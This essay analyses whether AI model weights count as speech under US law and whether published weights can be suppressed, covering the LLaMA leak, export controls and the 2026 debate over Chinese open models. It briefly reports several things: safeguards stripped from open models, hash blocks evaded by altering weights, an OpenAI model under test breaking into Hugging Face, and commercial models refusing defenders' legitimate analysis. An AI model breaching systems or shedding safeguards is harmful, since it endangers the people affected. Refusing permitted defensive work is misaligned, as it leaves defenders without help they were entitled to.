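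Trade secret law protects only information that is not generally known, so enough copying ends the protection. The anti-circumvention rule does not depend on secrecy, so the same copying did not remove the legal basis for the studios' case in New York.

The same distinction would apply to model weights. A company whose weights leaked could use trade-secret law against the first few people who posted them, but its position would weaken as copies spread. A company that published its weights on purpose would have no secret to protect. But if Congress banned the distribution of models with some dangerous capability, a person who hosted one could not expect to avoid liability by showing that hundreds of other websites hosted it too.

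### Are weights speech?

The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because people use it to communicate with each other, and Rozenshtein starts from that reasoning. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. A reader who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from the list of numbers. People understand a model by running it or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights mainly instruct machines and resemble object code more than source code.

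Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because they convey information about themselves, even if publishing them is the best way to tell other researchers what is in them. The argument comes from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger* on this point. Kerr observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over, and that robbing a bank teaches a lot about bank robbery, but if conveying information about itself made something speech, everything would be speech.

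Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A law against sharing weights could violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, though most users reach models through the cloud. Someone might also distribute weights as a protest, in the way Muffett's T-shirts were a protest, but against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under the easier test.

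Mark and Scher, who want the government to restrict dangerous models, reach a similar result by separating a model's algorithms from its weights. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. The weights have a weaker claim to protection, in their view, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one.

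In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes nearly the opposite view of what is protected. He regards the algorithms as instructions, which courts have long let governments regulate, and the weights of a language model as data. The data represent a huge collection of human writing, selected by developers. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

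Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, yet the music and messages they carry are speech. Rozenshtein's test looks too strict here, since a film file is just as unreadable without software. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because a CD player plays back a song that somebody recorded, whereas a language model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that models depart further from their sources than ordinary compression does, but sees no reason in existing law why this should matter.

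Even if Paradis is right that weights are speech, strict scrutiny does not necessarily apply. DeCSS was speech, and the New York courts applied the easier test because Congress had regulated what the program did. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) applied this argument to a California bill, later vetoed, that would have restricted the release of models able to help cause mass casualties. They argue that the bill targeted capabilities, not opinions, and compare it to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government would fail First Amendment review.

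Paradis would answer that the algorithms perform the functions and the weights only store information. That distinction is hard to apply to an actual model, because the same short program can run many different models, both harmless and dangerous, and the difference between them is in their weights.

His argument is stronger where the danger comes from what a model tells people. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit distinguished programs from recipes because a recipe has no effect until a person reads and follows it. A model that breaks into computers by itself fits the court's description of DeCSS quite well. A model that explains to a user how to make a weapon is closer to a recipe, and a law against it looks more like a law against information. Even then the government might win. The court noted that other courts had refused to protect instructions for building explosives or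 evading tax, though one had protected instructions for a dangerous sex act. Salib and colleagues also expect that the worst capabilities would fall into categories of speech that the Supreme Court already lets governments restrict.

### What a licensing law would need

No court is known to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (28 October 2026), Vagle still called the question unclear. He argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, so that the system would not depend on the answer.

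Licensing needs particular care because it stops publication in advance. American judges call this a prior restraint and distrust it more than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly and, to ban a film, went to court and proved its case there. The court also had to rule promptly. A licensing office that could leave an application for an open model unanswered for a year would probably violate these rules if weights counted as speech.

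Mark and Scher think that courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models, even if the First Amendment covers them. They are much less confident that courts would accept a law making AI research secret. Judges would presume such a law unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A file of weights would therefore probably be easier to ban under American law than a paper explaining how to make one.

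## Could published model weights be suppressed in practice?

The protesters were right that nobody could recall DeCSS or the "09 F9" key. But both were tiny, and DeCSS ran on a home computer. Model weights are far larger, and running the best ones takes hardware that few people own.

### Size and hardware

The 16-byte AACS key is 32 characters long in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation people used to write it. A model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Printed in hexadecimal at 3,000 characters a page, it would fill about 93 million pages, so people couldn't share it in a song as they did the key.

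The leading open-weight models of 2026 are larger still. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and would fill about a billion pages if printed.

Copying a file of this size is still easy. Kimi K3 fits on one hard drive, and a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download it in about a day and a half, much less than the 12 days a Norwegian court allowed for sending a single film in 1999.

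Running the model is the hard part, because the weights have to stay in fast memory while it works. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for serving the model to users. A cluster of sixteen small Nvidia workstations would also have enough memory and would cost a little over $100,000. A small company or a criminal gang could afford that, but most people who want to use Kimi K3 will pay a host that runs it in a data centre.

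| | DeCSS | "09 F9" key | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 600 characters in its shortest versions | 16 bytes | 1.56 terabytes |
| What a user needs | A home computer with a DVD drive | Decryption software and the disc's Volume ID | A cluster of AI chips, or a host that has one |
| If someone alters it | Still works if the new version does the same job | Useless if one digit is wrong | Usually still works after small changes |
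| Remedy after release | None that worked | New discs that the key cannot open | None for downloaded copies |

Hosts are a point of control that the studios never had. Few companies have enough chips to serve a model of this size, and those that do have known addresses and a lot to lose. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thinks the main gap is hosts outside the United States, and he wants an agreement with China to close it.

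People can get weights directly from each other, and many models are small enough to run at home, so MacCarthy goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to use one of these services. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight takes 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta learned in 2023 that leaked weights are hard to get back. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. In a torrent, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so a court has no central server to shut down.

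Meta sent copyright takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub removed a popular download script, but the torrent stayed up. By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had trained a version of that model to follow instructions.

This was a weak test of a determined campaign, because Meta soon had little reason to continue. In July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. The first version's licence did affect businesses, though. It barred commercial use, so developers trained replacements, such as OpenLLaMA, that companies could use lawfully. The law had affected DVD software in much the same way.

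Protesters could also copy a torrent's identifier, the number that lets a computer find the torrent. It is typically 20 bytes long, four more than the AACS key, and would fit on a T-shirt. But it works only while somebody keeps sharing the file, and an American court might treat it as the New York courts treated Corley's links to DeCSS.

### Altered copies

Websites often block a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A model usually works just as well after small changes to its weights, so someone sharing it could get past the block by altering them slightly. This method would not have helped people spread the AACS key, because the key doesn't work if even one digit is wrong.

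People often change weights for ordinary reasons. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so 0.4137 might become 0.4. Going from two bytes per weight to four bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight and shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Hardly any of the original bytes remain. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also changes the weights. Brian Fehrman, a host of the security podcast AI Security Ops, pointed out that someone could alter the last decimal place of some weights and leave the output virtually unchanged, and he asked when it would stop being the same model.

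His question is harder to settle with a filter than in court. A law on AI could be as broad as the New York order against DeCSS, and cover every model derived from Kimi K3 or every model with some dangerous ability. An investigator who had the weights of both Kimi K3 and a suspected derivative could often show that one came from the other, since light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. But the investigator would first have to get the suspected derivative's weights, and a company that runs a model on its own servers gives customers only the model's answers.

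In a November 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a similar point, comparing Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which American networks had to remove at great expense. An engineer can find a radio on a mast and take it down, but a model can pass from one product to another under a new name, and the final customer may never learn where it came from. The committees also reported that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

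### A model the government could switch off

The US government has shown that it can quickly stop a model that stays on its developer's servers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

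The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the directive a misunderstanding but complied. A letter to one company was enough to remove a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have stopped only Anthropic's own service, and every downloaded copy would have kept working.

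The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the announcement on 1 July. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, took the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain when people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. He may be right, but the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, so it may have got what it wanted.

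Competitors noticed. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that nobody could cut them off. A ban on one open model would have the same problem, because its users could switch to an open model from another developer or country.

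### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 started a political argument in July 2026 because it came close to the best American models and anyone could download it. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions. A White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained a model on the outputs of Anthropic's.

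Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter against restrictions that 25 companies, investors and foundations published on 24 July. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still opposed a ban, arguing mainly that open models keep prices down and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

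On AI Security Ops, the hosts discussed a real case in which defenders relied on an open-weight model. An OpenAI model under test had broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, the commercial models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so the staff used GLM, an open-weight model from China. One host, Derek Banks, was surprised by the refusals, since he could usually get commercial models to help by explaining that his work was authorised.

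Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He agreed that nobody can withdraw released weights, and wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

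Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He thought restrictions would leave the rest of the world building on Chinese tools.

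Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought that barring companies from using or hosting open models would be an effective ban. Ethan Robish, also a host of AI Security Ops, described how such a ban might work. Anyone could keep the weights, but no company could run them for others. Few people could run the largest models themselves, and he expected foreign hosts to have too few chips for everyone who turned to them.

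The November report shows how many companies such a rule would affect. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers or had a contract with them. A rule would therefore have to ban using the models, not just buying from Chinese labs, to cover either company.

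The two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed a narrower restriction than Mollick's ban. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also asked for records of which models a product contains and for an American programme to build open models, since companies had chosen the Chinese ones because they were cheap and good.

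### Before release and after

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint because people need them to train and run large models. Chip controls can slow the development of the next model, and they limit how many people a foreign host can serve with the current one.

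Controls on weights have to come before publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The requirement did not cover open weights, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Under such a rule, the government could punish a company for exporting secret weights, and good security could prevent their theft, but neither helps once the weights are on Hugging Face.

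Safety tests also belong before release, provided someone can stop a model that fails. One objection is that the government learns little from testing an open model, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is true, but the company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off the user. Testers could better answer the objection by removing the safeguards first and seeing what the model can do without them.

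A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data before releasing the model, and the score on Moonshot's own test of writing working attacks fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. Users cannot undo this just by training the model to stop refusing, because they would have to teach it the missing skills. But the model has not lost very much, since it still scores 81 percent.

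Once the weights are published, governments can still act against hosts, business users and websites that offer the files. Sanctions on the developer may discourage its next release. None of these measures removes the model from a computer that already has it.

### How many copies are too many?

Whether suppression works depends on the harm it is supposed to prevent. The House committees were worried partly about American companies coming to depend on Chinese technology. A ban on business use could solve most of that problem even if hobbyists kept copies of Kimi K3.

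The amount of ordinary cybercrime also depends partly on how many people attempt it. The committees cited public reports that an attacker who breached South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If such models were harder to find and run, fewer people would attempt such attacks. A government might be satisfied with stopping less sophisticated attackers, even though the law firm Mishcon de Reya is surely right that restrictions will not stop sophisticated ones.

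The arithmetic is less encouraging for a harm that one person can cause alone. Suppose that 100,000 people use a dangerous model, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, and that a ban stops 99 percent of them from using it. If the ban removed users at random, the chance of a disaster would fall from almost certain to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. In practice, it would deter casual users first. The original 100,000 would include about ten people who would cause a disaster, and if all of them kept their copies, the ban would not reduce the risk.

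Amodei's example of such a harm is a virus that could start a pandemic. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make one quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can repair the flaws that a published model finds, much as AACS LA could issue new discs. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be repaired so readily, so a model with this ability would have to be stopped before its weights were published.
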